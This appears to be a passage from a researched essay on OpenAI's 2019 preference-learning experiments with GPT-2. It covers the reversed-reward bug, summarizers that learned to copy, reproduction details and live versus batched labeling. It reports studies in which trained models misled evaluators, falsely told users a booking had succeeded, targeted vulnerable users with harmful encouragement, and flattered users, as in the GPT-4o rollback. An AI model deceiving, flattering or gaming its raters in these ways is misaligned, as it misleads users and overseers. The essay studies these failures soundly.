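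### Judging a model with the people who trained it

According to OpenAI's announcement, the 88% and 86% come from "the same human labelers used to train them". The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high score shows that the reward model learned what the labelers tend to choose and that the policy learned to produce it. If the labelers share a habit unrelated to the intended style, training will reinforce that habit and the evaluation will count it as success.

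Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on 100 sentiment questions, using samples from the reference model. Two researchers picked the same continuation 62% of the time, a researcher and a labeler 44%, and two labelers 38%, compared with 25% for random choices. (The paper's main text gives 38% for researchers and labelers, but a table in the appendix gives that figure for pairs of labelers.) The labels were therefore informative but very noisy. Thousands of labels largely average out random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a habit the labelers share.

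The risk is smaller for these tasks than for most. Anyone can tell in a few seconds whether a sentence is cheerful, and the researchers published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. Checking a summary takes longer because the reader also has to read the source.

### The run with a reversed reward

While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, so the policy learned to write the opposite of what the labelers wanted. They write that this would normally lead to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was trained toward negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The researchers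 were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The paper's description of the reversal is easy to misread. The intended objective is, on average, $r - \beta\,\text{KL}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. Reversing both signs would give $-r + \beta\,\text{KL}$. That cannot be what happened, because it would reward the policy for moving away from ordinary language.

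| Effective objective | Effect of the KL term | Text to expect |
|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta\,\text{KL}$ | Keeps the policy near the reference model | Fluent and highly rated |
| $-r + \beta\,\text{KL}$ | Drives the policy away from it | Gibberish |
| $-r - \beta\,\text{KL}$ | Keeps the policy near the reference model | Fluent and rated as badly as possible |

The middle objective strongly favors gibberish. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at every step at least one token has a probability of 1 in 50,257 or less under the reference model. A policy that always picked such a token would reach a divergence of at least $24 \times \log 50{,}257$, or about 260 nats, over a 24-token continuation. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the starting value in the code that OpenAI later released, this would add 39 to the reward. The reward model's scores would hardly matter, because their standard deviation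 on ordinary samples is only 1. The KL controller would make the problem worse, because with this sign each increase in $\beta$ would push the policy further from the reference model.

Only the last objective fits the outcome. Its best policy follows from the formula for the intended objective with $-r$ in place of $r$, so each text's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$. The penalty still limits the policy's divergence from the reference model, but 10 nats allows large changes. If a policy produces only one kind of text, with the same relative probabilities as the reference model, its divergence is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of that kind of text in the reference model's output. The policy could therefore switch entirely to a kind of text that makes up about 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's continuations and still meet the sentiment task's target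 of 10 nats.

One way to arrive at this objective is to reverse the penalty first and then the total:

$$-(r + \beta\,\text{KL}) = -r - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

On this reading, "the reward" in the paper's account means the whole modified reward, and the second reversal restores the penalty to its proper direction. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post shows the faulty code, so the objective is inferred from the result, and how the code came to produce it is a guess. Jai and Writer (2024) make the same guess in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a script for an educational video. They suggest that someone deleted a single minus sign in code used for both the penalty and the total.

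Every other part of the system worked. The labelers had followed their instructions, the reward model had learned what they disliked, and the penalty kept the text readable. A less accurate reward model would have produced a less offensive policy. More labeling would not have helped, because each time the labelers rejected an explicit continuation, the reward model would have learned more precisely what the policy should write. The video script describes the labelers trying to correct the policy by rejecting such text during the run, although the paper does not say whether the run used live labels.

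As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeler halt a training run, much as any worker in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord after noticing a fault. Labelers are well placed to do this because they may be reading samples while the researchers are away. The mechanism would work only if they see text from the current policy, as they do when labeling continues during training. If they label only samples from the original model, they finish before the policy begins to change.

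### Debate about the incident

Jai and Writer present the run as a case of outer misalignment, in which people fail to specify correctly what an AI system should do. The term fits only loosely, because the instructions and the learned reward were sound and the mistake was in how the program used them. Jai and Writer also ask what would have happened with a more capable model or a less noticeable error. A commenter on the script objected that the only actual harm was annoying some content moderators.

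In the LessWrong thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the original poster worried that a more capable AI with a reversed objective would seek the outcomes people consider worst, including some worse than extinction. One participant replied that such a system would not learn fast enough to stop people from switching it off. This participant estimated a less than one in a million chance that a system trained from scratch on the reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. In their experience of making this mistake, the most likely result was a system that failed to learn at all.

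Another participant was less reassured, because the error had already happened once at a major AI company, some future system might learn faster than expected, and the people in charge might be negligent. This participant had estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 3,000 and lowered that by about a factor of ten after reading the reply. Another argument in the thread was that a reversed sign leads to the worst outcome only if nearly everything else works, including an accurate description of human values. With a poor description, the system would do something harmful or useless, but not the exact opposite of what people want.

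Pretraining had already taught GPT-2 to write before the 2019 run, and the reversed reward only redirected that ability, which helps explain why it learned so quickly instead of failing. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure accepted that a reversed sign was more plausible in an already capable system with a goal added afterwards, but doubted that developers would build advanced AI that way. The same participant said that OpenAI had turned its system off, but the run had ended before anyone noticed the error. The error was obvious to anyone who looked at the output, so the incident gives little evidence about errors that are hard to see. It does show that an obvious error can last for a whole run when nobody is looking.

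### What outsiders found in the code

OpenAI released part of its code with the paper, in a repository called *lm-human-preferences*. According to the repository's description, the code can train a reward model from human labels and then fine-tune a policy on that reward. It does not include the software for collecting labels, so it supports only the setup in which people label samples from the original model. OpenAI had tested the release only on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, although the human labels that came with it were from runs with the larger model. The repository is now archived, with a warning that the code may no longer work after a move to a different storage provider.

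In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes trying the method on poetry and on folk tunes written as text. He could not improve the samples and suspected that he had too few ratings. If the method relies on what the model learned in pretraining, tunes should also be harder, because web pages contain far more cheerful and gloomy prose than good and bad melodies in text notation.

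A more systematic study came four years after the release. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra first got the original program running, which required a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 graphics processors. Part of OpenAI's data was lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. They then rewrote the program in current software and got nearly identical learning curves on both style tasks, which confirms that they had identified the details that matter to training. The comparison used no new human judgments, so it does not test the 88% and 86% figures.

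The most consequential detail was in Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into changes of a network's parameters. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that limits the step when gradients are tiny. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow library, where the constant keeps its value throughout. In PyTorch, the library that most researchers now use, its effective value after $t$ updates is

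$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 - b^t}$$

where $b$ is a decay rate, normally 0.999. At the first update this is only about 3% of $\varepsilon$, so the same setting allows larger steps early in training. Hugging Face's measurements after the first two epochs show the difference.

| | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | Rewritten Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence caused by the updates (nats) | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
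| Largest factor by which a token's probability rose | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Share of changes that PPO clipped as too large | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With the smallest GPT-2, the two versions reached roughly the same final performance. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version caused early spikes in the divergence from the reference model. In one sentiment run, the divergence reached 17.5 nats, against a target of 6. (The reproduction used a target of 6 for both styles, whereas the paper gives 10 for sentiment.) A researcher who saw such spikes might well have blamed the reward model or the KL coefficient.

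The sampling temperature is also easy to get wrong, because the program has to divide the logits by 0.7 when it computes the probability of a text as well as when it generates one. In an informal test without the division, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also has to be off. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the 2020 summarization work, explains that dropout gives the same text a different probability each time. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and causes PPO to register a change in the policy before any update has taken place.

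The 2023 post also contains a small sign error, in its explanation of the KL penalty. It multiplies the log ratio by $\beta$ and adds the result to the reward, omitting the minus sign in the paper's formula. Taken literally, this would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The error seems to be only in the explanation, since a program with that sign would be unlikely to have matched OpenAI's curves.

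Huang and his coauthors could not reproduce the behavior that Ziegler and colleagues had reported for their summarizers. Training was brittle, and although the reward went up, the summaries showed signs of overfitting. One run took almost four days on a machine that cost about $31 an hour, or roughly $3,000 in all.

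## The 2019 summarizers that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarizers for Reddit posts and news articles, using 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 labels. That was three to twelve times as many as they had used for their main style models.

The policy received up to 500 tokens of a post or article, followed by the cue "TL;DR:", and wrote up to 75 tokens. A summary needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75, instead of the period required in the story tasks, so most of the trained models' summaries were about the same length.

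The instructions told labelers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. They described a bad summary as one that includes information that is not in the source or, for news, quotations that do not appear there verbatim, and they did not discourage copying.

### Human summaries lose to copied sentences

The researchers compared systems on 1,024 posts or articles, deciding each comparison by a majority vote of three labelers, as in the story tasks. The systems included lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, and a supervised model, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the dataset's human-written summaries. For both the model trained with 60,000 labels and lead-3, the table gives the percentage of sources on which it beat each opponent.

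| Opponent | 60,000-label model, Reddit | 60,000-label model, news | Lead-3, Reddit | Lead-3, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 96 | 91 | – | – |
| Supervised model | 97 | 80 | 97 | 89 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 80 | 74 | 75 | 85 |
| Human-written summaries | 96 | 84 | 97 | 89 |
| Lead-3 | 45 | 40 | – | – |

Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences without interpreting them, beat both the human-written summaries and the trained GPT-2 model. Its margins over the human-written summaries were slightly wider than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's wins over those summaries don't show that it had learned to summarize better than people.

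The narrow losses to lead-3 may be partly chance, because results varied a good deal between training runs. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time but the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time. On news, the figures were 47% and 62%. Variation this large could account for the difference between a 45% win rate and a tie, but not for a 96% win rate.

### What the summarizers wrote

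The trained models had mostly learned to copy. They took 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries word for word from the source. Earlier summarizers often had a special mechanism for copying, but GPT-2 had none, so the copying came entirely from training.

One of the published samples summarizes an article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane that bad weather had grounded in China during a flight around the world. The human-written summary says that the plane "is stuck in China" and that the flight is meant to demonstrate renewable energy. The trained model's summary only repeats the article's first two sentences, including the phrase "overnight pit stop", so it covers what happened but omits the flight's purpose.

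In this case the model produced almost exactly what lead-3 would have produced. In others it started copying further down. A Reddit post about the singer Emma Blackery begins with "Okay" and a remark about why its author is posting. The model skipped that paragraph and started at "I am a musician myself".

Ziegler and colleagues measured copying by counting how often a summary began with the first three words of its source. The 60,000-label models did so for 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles. The rate fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a word such as "hi", "okay" or "so", and to 1.4% for articles with a colon in the first three words, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown".

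The labels may not have taught the fine-tuned model to avoid uninformative openings, because the pretrained model already avoided them. On news articles, the pretrained model copied the first three words 10.4% of the time overall, but only 1.0% of the time when they contained a colon. Rewarding all copying equally would make every copied opening more probable by the same factor, so uninformative ones would still be rare among them. The researchers therefore write that they cannot show that the reward model learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

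### Copying as a way to be accurate

The paper's first explanation is that copying is the easiest way to avoid false statements. The pretrained model sometimes copied, and the copied text was usually true, while much of what it wrote in its own words was false. Labelers who followed the instructions would choose the copies, and training would make copying more common.

To check this, the researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it. The table shows the results alongside the share of copied sentences, which OpenAI published in its 2019 post, and the average of three ROUGE scores.

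| | Copied sentences, Reddit / news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit / news | ROUGE, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.57 / 20.63 |
| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.88 / 31.08 |
| Pretrained model, then 60,000 labels | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.23 / 28.73 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.48 / 31.60 |
| Lead-3 | 100% / 100% | – | 11.75 / 31.55 |
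| Human-written summaries | 1% / 3% | – | – |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gaps between 26 and 8 and between 29 and 19 are too large to be chance. The supervised model often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a statement that was not in the source. Its entire summary of one Reddit post was "10/10 would watch again", although the poster had enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought the seventh was terrible.

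A copied statement usually stays true, but it can become false if the summary leaves out a qualifier. In a post about a disputed vote count, the author illustrated a possible error with invented figures, introduced by "E.g." The 60,000-label model copied the figures without the "E.g.", so its summary reads as if the voting machine had actually shown them.

This explanation accounts for the wins over the pretrained and supervised models, whose summaries were mostly or often wrong, but not for the wins over human-written summaries. OpenAI's researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and thought they conveyed the overall message better than the copies did. If labelers had chosen for accuracy alone, lead-3 should have roughly tied with the human-written summaries.

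### Copying as a labeler's shortcut

The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. They had a reason to work fast, and recognizing a copied sentence takes much less time than checking a paraphrase against the source. According to OpenAI, they could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler using this rule would prefer lead-3 to a careful human summary nearly every time, as the labelers did.

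Agreement rates give some further support. On Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed slightly more often than a labeler and a researcher did, as we would expect if labelers shared a rule that the researchers did not use. Still, the rule is only inferred from the votes, and nobody reports watching labelers work or asking them for their reasons.

Labelers also had legitimate reasons to reject some of the human-written summaries. The one for the post about Emma Blackery reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeler could prefer three sentences from the post without taking a shortcut. The 2019 comparisons were also not corrected for length, and a longer summary can cover more.

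In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues examined the news summaries again with new, more closely supervised labelers. These labelers also preferred lead-3, giving it an average of 6.23 on a 1-to-7 scale, against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Lead-3 was about 50% longer (475 characters against 314). The researchers estimated that it would have scored 5.68 at equal length, still slightly higher than the human-written summaries.

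The researchers then checked whether the labelers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the human-written summary, and in only 7 had they rated the human-written summary higher by that much. Of the human-written summaries in those 20 cases, 13 left out a key point of the article, and 10 contained information that the article did not. Both faults probably arose because the dataset uses news sites' highlights as summaries. The sites often wrote these for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

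The first sentences of a news article usually contain the main facts, so a preference for lead-3 on news does not by itself show that labelers were careless, and some of the 89% in 2019 was probably deserved.

Reddit is a better test, because people telling a story about themselves rarely start with the main point. In the 2020 project, copied sentences scored poorly with the new labelers, and reward models trained on these labelers' choices scored the Reddit posters' own summaries above lead-3 between 56% and 63% of the time. In 2019, lead-3 had won 97% of the time. Some of this reversal is due to the data, since the 2020 project had removed very short and low-quality summaries. Filtering is unlikely to explain all of it, so the shortcut remains the most likely reason for the 2019 result on Reddit.

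The 2020 data also suggest that some preference for copying is sensible. When people compared two summaries by the smaller supervised model, researchers chose the one with more copied word pairs 62% of the time, and labelers did so 58% of the time. The model's own wording was unreliable enough that copying was a modest sign of quality. The 2019 labelers probably went wrong by relying on this sign so heavily that little else affected their choices.

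### Starting from a supervised model

Ziegler and colleagues also used 60,000 labels to fine-tune the supervised model instead of the pretrained one. The resulting model copied far less (6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news) and scored highest of all their models on ROUGE, the field's standard measure of summary quality at the time.

Labelers preferred the copying model to the one with higher ROUGE scores 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. Accuracy supported their preference, since only 11 of the other model's 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. ROUGE could not detect these errors because it counts shared words, and a summary with two names swapped has nearly the same words as a correct one.

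The labels barely improved the supervised model's accuracy, from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, which is well within chance. This is the strongest sign that the reward model had not learned to recognize false statements, because if it had, the policy should have learned to avoid them in its own wording too. GPT-2 may have been too weak to paraphrase reliably, but then no reward could have produced what the researchers wanted.

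The reason this model copied so little is less clear. On news, the supervised model already copied 16% of sentences, compared with 8% for the pretrained model, so there were examples of copying for the reward to reinforce.

### Whether the labelers or the reward model failed

The copying models exploited the labelers, which is a different problem from exploiting the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers want, how people rate an output, and the score that training uses as a substitute for those ratings.

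A policy is exploiting the reward model if the model's score rises while people's ratings fall. OpenAI deliberately produced this failure in 2020. In 2019, however, the score and the ratings rose together. The reward model had correctly predicted that labelers would choose copied sentences, and the policy learned to produce them. The problem was that the labelers' choices didn't match the summaries the researchers wanted.

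More labels on the policy's current output can correct a reward model that misjudges it, because labelers will reject the bad samples. They do not help when labelers approve of the bad samples, and may teach the reward model the labelers' shortcut more precisely. For that problem, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, since they could do neither without reading it.

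A mild preference among labelers can be enough to cause an extreme habit in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this happens. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait that labelers favor. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose that the reference model copies with probability $p$, and that copied text earns $\Delta$ more reward than other text. The best policy then copies with a probability $q$ given by

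$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The 2019 figures give a rough illustration of this formula. On news, the share of copied sentences rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 430. With the coefficient of 0.1 used there, that increase requires a $\Delta$ of 0.61, or about 0.6 standard deviations of reward. On Reddit, the share rose from 3.7% to 71%, and with a coefficient of 0.03 the required $\Delta$ is only 0.12. The calculation treats each sentence separately and assumes that training reached the optimum, so the true gaps were probably different. Still, it shows that a modest reward advantage for copying was enough to produce summaries made up mostly of copied sentences.

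In practice, rewards vary both among copied texts and among texts that aren't copied. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for outputs that have it than for outputs that don't. With a weak penalty, this average depends mostly on the highest rewards, so a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy more common even if sycophantic answers get lower rewards on average. The effect is small when the reference model almost always or almost never shows the trait.

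In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and behavior shifted in every configuration they tried. As a remedy, they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. A penalty on copying would have been easy to add in 2019, since a program can detect copied sentences. But GPT-2's own sentences were so often false that less copying would probably have made the summaries less accurate.

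### Answers that convince without being correct

Copying was easy to notice, but Wen and colleagues looked for a less visible version of the problem, in which a model learns to persuade people that wrong answers are right. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then judged 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

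For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
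|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to try.

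These results are less secure than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the study's code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only score an argument on whether it sounded right. The original study's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that this was deliberate and reflected the limited information available to human judges in earlier work.

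Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model that had a longer context, and they gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators, so they did not test directly whether people were still misled.

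The rerun makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads people as strongly as the original figures suggest. It also fits the 2019 experience, because a reward model without the story resembles a labeler who does not read the article. Neither can check the output against its source, so training improves whatever can be judged without it. The comparison is imperfect because, in the successful run, the policy also had more of the story and could find more of the answers.

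### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for approval can reward a model for misleading people. They distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users, and note that the problem has already occurred in products trained on users' ratings. Users usually know less than trained annotators about what a good answer requires, and they have personal reasons to prefer some answers.

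Paid annotation has this problem too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human preference data and found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the chatbot had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

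In another task, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rated good advice highly, and as few as 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges. The chatbot learned to recognize this minority from details in their background and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An average rating over all users would hardly reveal this behavior. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop it but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests.

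Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided which replies those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after the release.

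The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several changes were made at once, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

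Like the 2019 summaries, the new version seemed to please the people whose approval counted, in this case a small number of users who tried it before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add a sycophancy test.

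## Live labeling in 2019 and why it was given up

OpenAI trained its main story models on labels it had collected before policy training began, and its main summarizers on labels that people supplied during policy training. It gave up live labeling after the 2019 project. Its reasons are easy to misread because the papers use "online" and "offline" in different senses to describe three arrangements.

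In live labeling, people keep judging samples while the policy trains. If they judge only samples from the original model, labeling ends before policy training begins. In batched labeling, people judge a large set of samples, the researchers train a new reward model and a new policy, and people then judge samples from that policy.

Ziegler and colleagues called live labeling "online" and labeling only the original model's outputs "offline". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", by which they meant labeling in batches. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called much the same arrangement "online" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added that this was not the usual meaning, since they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing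 to train the same one.

| Arrangement | Whose samples people judge | OpenAI's term, 2019 | OpenAI's term, 2020 | Anthropic's term, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original-model-only | The starting model's | Offline | – | – |
| Batched | Each newly trained policy's | Batched | Offline | Online |
| Live | The current policy's | Online | Online | – |

The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition of online training. It calls training online if the policy gets immediate feedback on its own samples, even when the feedback comes from a reward model. All three arrangements are online by that definition, because PPO always trains on text the policy has just written. The survey notes that other researchers count training against a fixed reward model as offline.

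### A reward model judging unfamiliar text

A reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike the samples that people labeled. The policy writes little such text at first, but PPO makes high-scoring text more common, including kinds that were rare among the labeled samples. The policy's scores may then rise only because the reward model overrates this text.

Summarization was more exposed to this problem than the story tasks. On news articles, the share of copied sentences rose from 8% in the pretrained model to 98% in the trained one. If 8% of the pretrained model's summaries had been plain copies, fewer than 4% of the four-sample questions would have contained two copies to compare. A reward model trained on such questions could learn that labelers preferred copies to other summaries, but it would learn much less about which passages were worth copying, which the trained policy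 had to choose nearly every time.

Live labeling was meant to keep the labeled samples similar to the text the policy was currently producing. People would judge new samples as the policy changed, and the reward model would learn from those judgments before the policy had changed much more.

### How the system worked

Labeling, reward model training and policy training all ran at the same time. A schedule kept them in step by setting how many labels the system needed before the policy could start episode $n$, where an episode is one prompt and the policy's output:

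$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{E}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ is the final number and $E$ is the total number of episodes, which was two million. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000. Halfway through, the expression in square brackets is 0.75, so the number of labels due is $10{,}000 + 0.75 \times 50{,}000$, or 47,500.

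| Share of policy training completed | Labels due |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 56,875 |
| 100% | 60,000 |

The schedule puts most of the labeling early in training. In this example, the first quarter of training needs 21,875 new labels and the last quarter only 3,125. An early label is more useful because it can influence the reward for the rest of the run.

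If the labelers fell behind, policy training paused until they caught up. The system kept them supplied by sending more questions whenever fewer than 1,000 were outstanding, so their answers lagged slightly behind the policy. At the start of the example, the schedule requires one new label every 20 episodes, so a queue of 1,000 questions corresponds to 20,000 episodes, or 1% of the run.

The system trained a reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during the run, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each retraining started from the pretrained language model and used all the labels collected so far. In the example, retraining would happen every 2,500 labels. The first would come after about 50,000 episodes, and 15 of the 19 would be complete halfway through the run. The last would come about 78% of the way through, so even with live labeling, the policy would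 train with a fixed reward model from then on.

Scale AI had to check the labelers' work at the same speed. It first taught the task to a few people it trusted and had them answer many questions about the starting model's samples. When several of them agreed on an answer, Scale used the question as a benchmark. It mixed these benchmarks into the real questions it sent to freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly.

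This check got weaker as training went on. At first a freelancer could not recognize a benchmark, because all the samples came from the same model. Later, a benchmark with four loosely worded summaries would have stood out among questions full of copied sentences, and a careless freelancer could have made an effort only on the benchmarks. The benchmarks also tested even honest freelancers on a kind of text that the policy was producing less and less.

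### Whether it helped

Live labeling showed no benefit on the story tasks but some on the summarization tasks. With 60,000 labels each, the live-labeled Reddit summarizer beat the one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs on 64% of posts, and the live-labeled news summarizer won on 65% of articles. These figures come from the paper's table of human evaluations. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit, perhaps because one of the two numbers was left over from an earlier draft. The 64% figure is safer to use because it appears with the full results.

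The wins are too large to be sampling error, but they could reflect differences between training runs. The Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 by nearly as much, and more labels should not have made it worse. The results on the two datasets agree, which makes this explanation less likely.

The average ROUGE scores are less convincing.

| Labels | Reddit | News |
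|---|---|---|
| 15,000, live | 10.13 | 29.63 |
| 30,000, live | 10.99 | 26.99 |
| 60,000, live | 11.23 | 28.73 |
| 60,000, original-model-only | 11.11 | 25.58 |

Live labeling gained about 3 points on news, but Ziegler and colleagues write that "it is possible that this gap is largely noise", because repeating runs with human labelers was too expensive. Other results support their caution. On news, the model with the fewest labels scored highest, 2.6 points above the model with twice as many. On Reddit, live labeling gained only 0.13 points.

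The human votes may also not have measured the quality of the summaries. These labelers favored copied sentences, and a reward model that matched their preferences more closely would have produced a policy that won more of their votes, whether or not its summaries were better. The results suggest that live labeling helped a policy please its labelers. Ziegler and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that live labeling was necessary for the best results on summarization.

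### Why OpenAI gave it up

Despite that conclusion, they planned not to use live labeling again, partly because of the software. Data collection, reward model training and policy training all ran in one distributed system, which was much more complicated than three separate programs, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

Experiments were also hard to debug. A change to the reward model altered the policy, which altered the samples that people labeled, which altered the next reward model, so it was difficult to work on one part at a time. To find a fault, the researchers often had to leave the live setup for a while and, for example, train a reward model by itself on existing labels. They then returned to live training until the next problem came up.

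The reason they stressed most was label quality. Scale worked hard to adapt its checks to the fast turnaround, but quality was still difficult to maintain over a long run. Drops in quality often became apparent only after training had finished, sometimes long after. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of their answers. Later reward models could be trained without those answers, since each started from scratch, but the policy had already been learning from rewards that the answers influenced.

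The available measurements of label quality cover only the starting model's samples, so they don't show how well people agreed once the policy had begun to copy, when quality was most at risk. On Reddit summaries, two labelers chose the same one of four samples 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Ziegler and colleagues blame the live setup for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding copying.

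That explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI had expected live labeling to be essential, so it used the same fast-turnaround rules even when collecting labels only on the original model's samples. The 2019 experiments include no slowly collected, carefully checked labels for comparison. Even with more time, Scale might still have missed the shortcut, because its checks relied mainly on agreement among labelers.

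### The batched proposal

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches as a middle ground. Labelers would judge samples from the pretrained model, and the researchers would train a reward model on those labels, freeze it, and fully train a policy against it. Labelers would then judge samples from the finished policy, and the process would repeat. The researchers could still train a new reward model from scratch in each round, using all the labels so far, because human data is too expensive for the dataset to grow very large.

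With this arrangement, labels can take days to arrive without holding up a training run, which leaves time to find poor labelers and discard their answers. If the reward model seems faulty, the researchers can work on it separately. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of dialogue systems by Li, Miller and colleagues, which found in simulation that live and batched training performed similarly.

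Collecting labels in batches also makes it easier to choose which samples people should label. The labels are used only to train the reward model by supervised learning, so existing active learning methods apply. These methods select the examples likely to teach a model the most, such as those it is uncertain about.

Batch labeling corrects errors more slowly. In the worked example, a live run gets its first new reward model after about 50,000 episodes. With a frozen reward model, a policy that learns to exploit an error in the scores can keep doing so until the run ends. Labelers would see the output only in the next batch, too late to halt a bad run with the emergency stop that Ziegler and colleagues proposed.

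OpenAI switched to collecting labels in batches for the 2020 summarizers. It also changed how it trained and supervised labelers at the same time, so the improvement in label quality that followed cannot be credited to batching alone.

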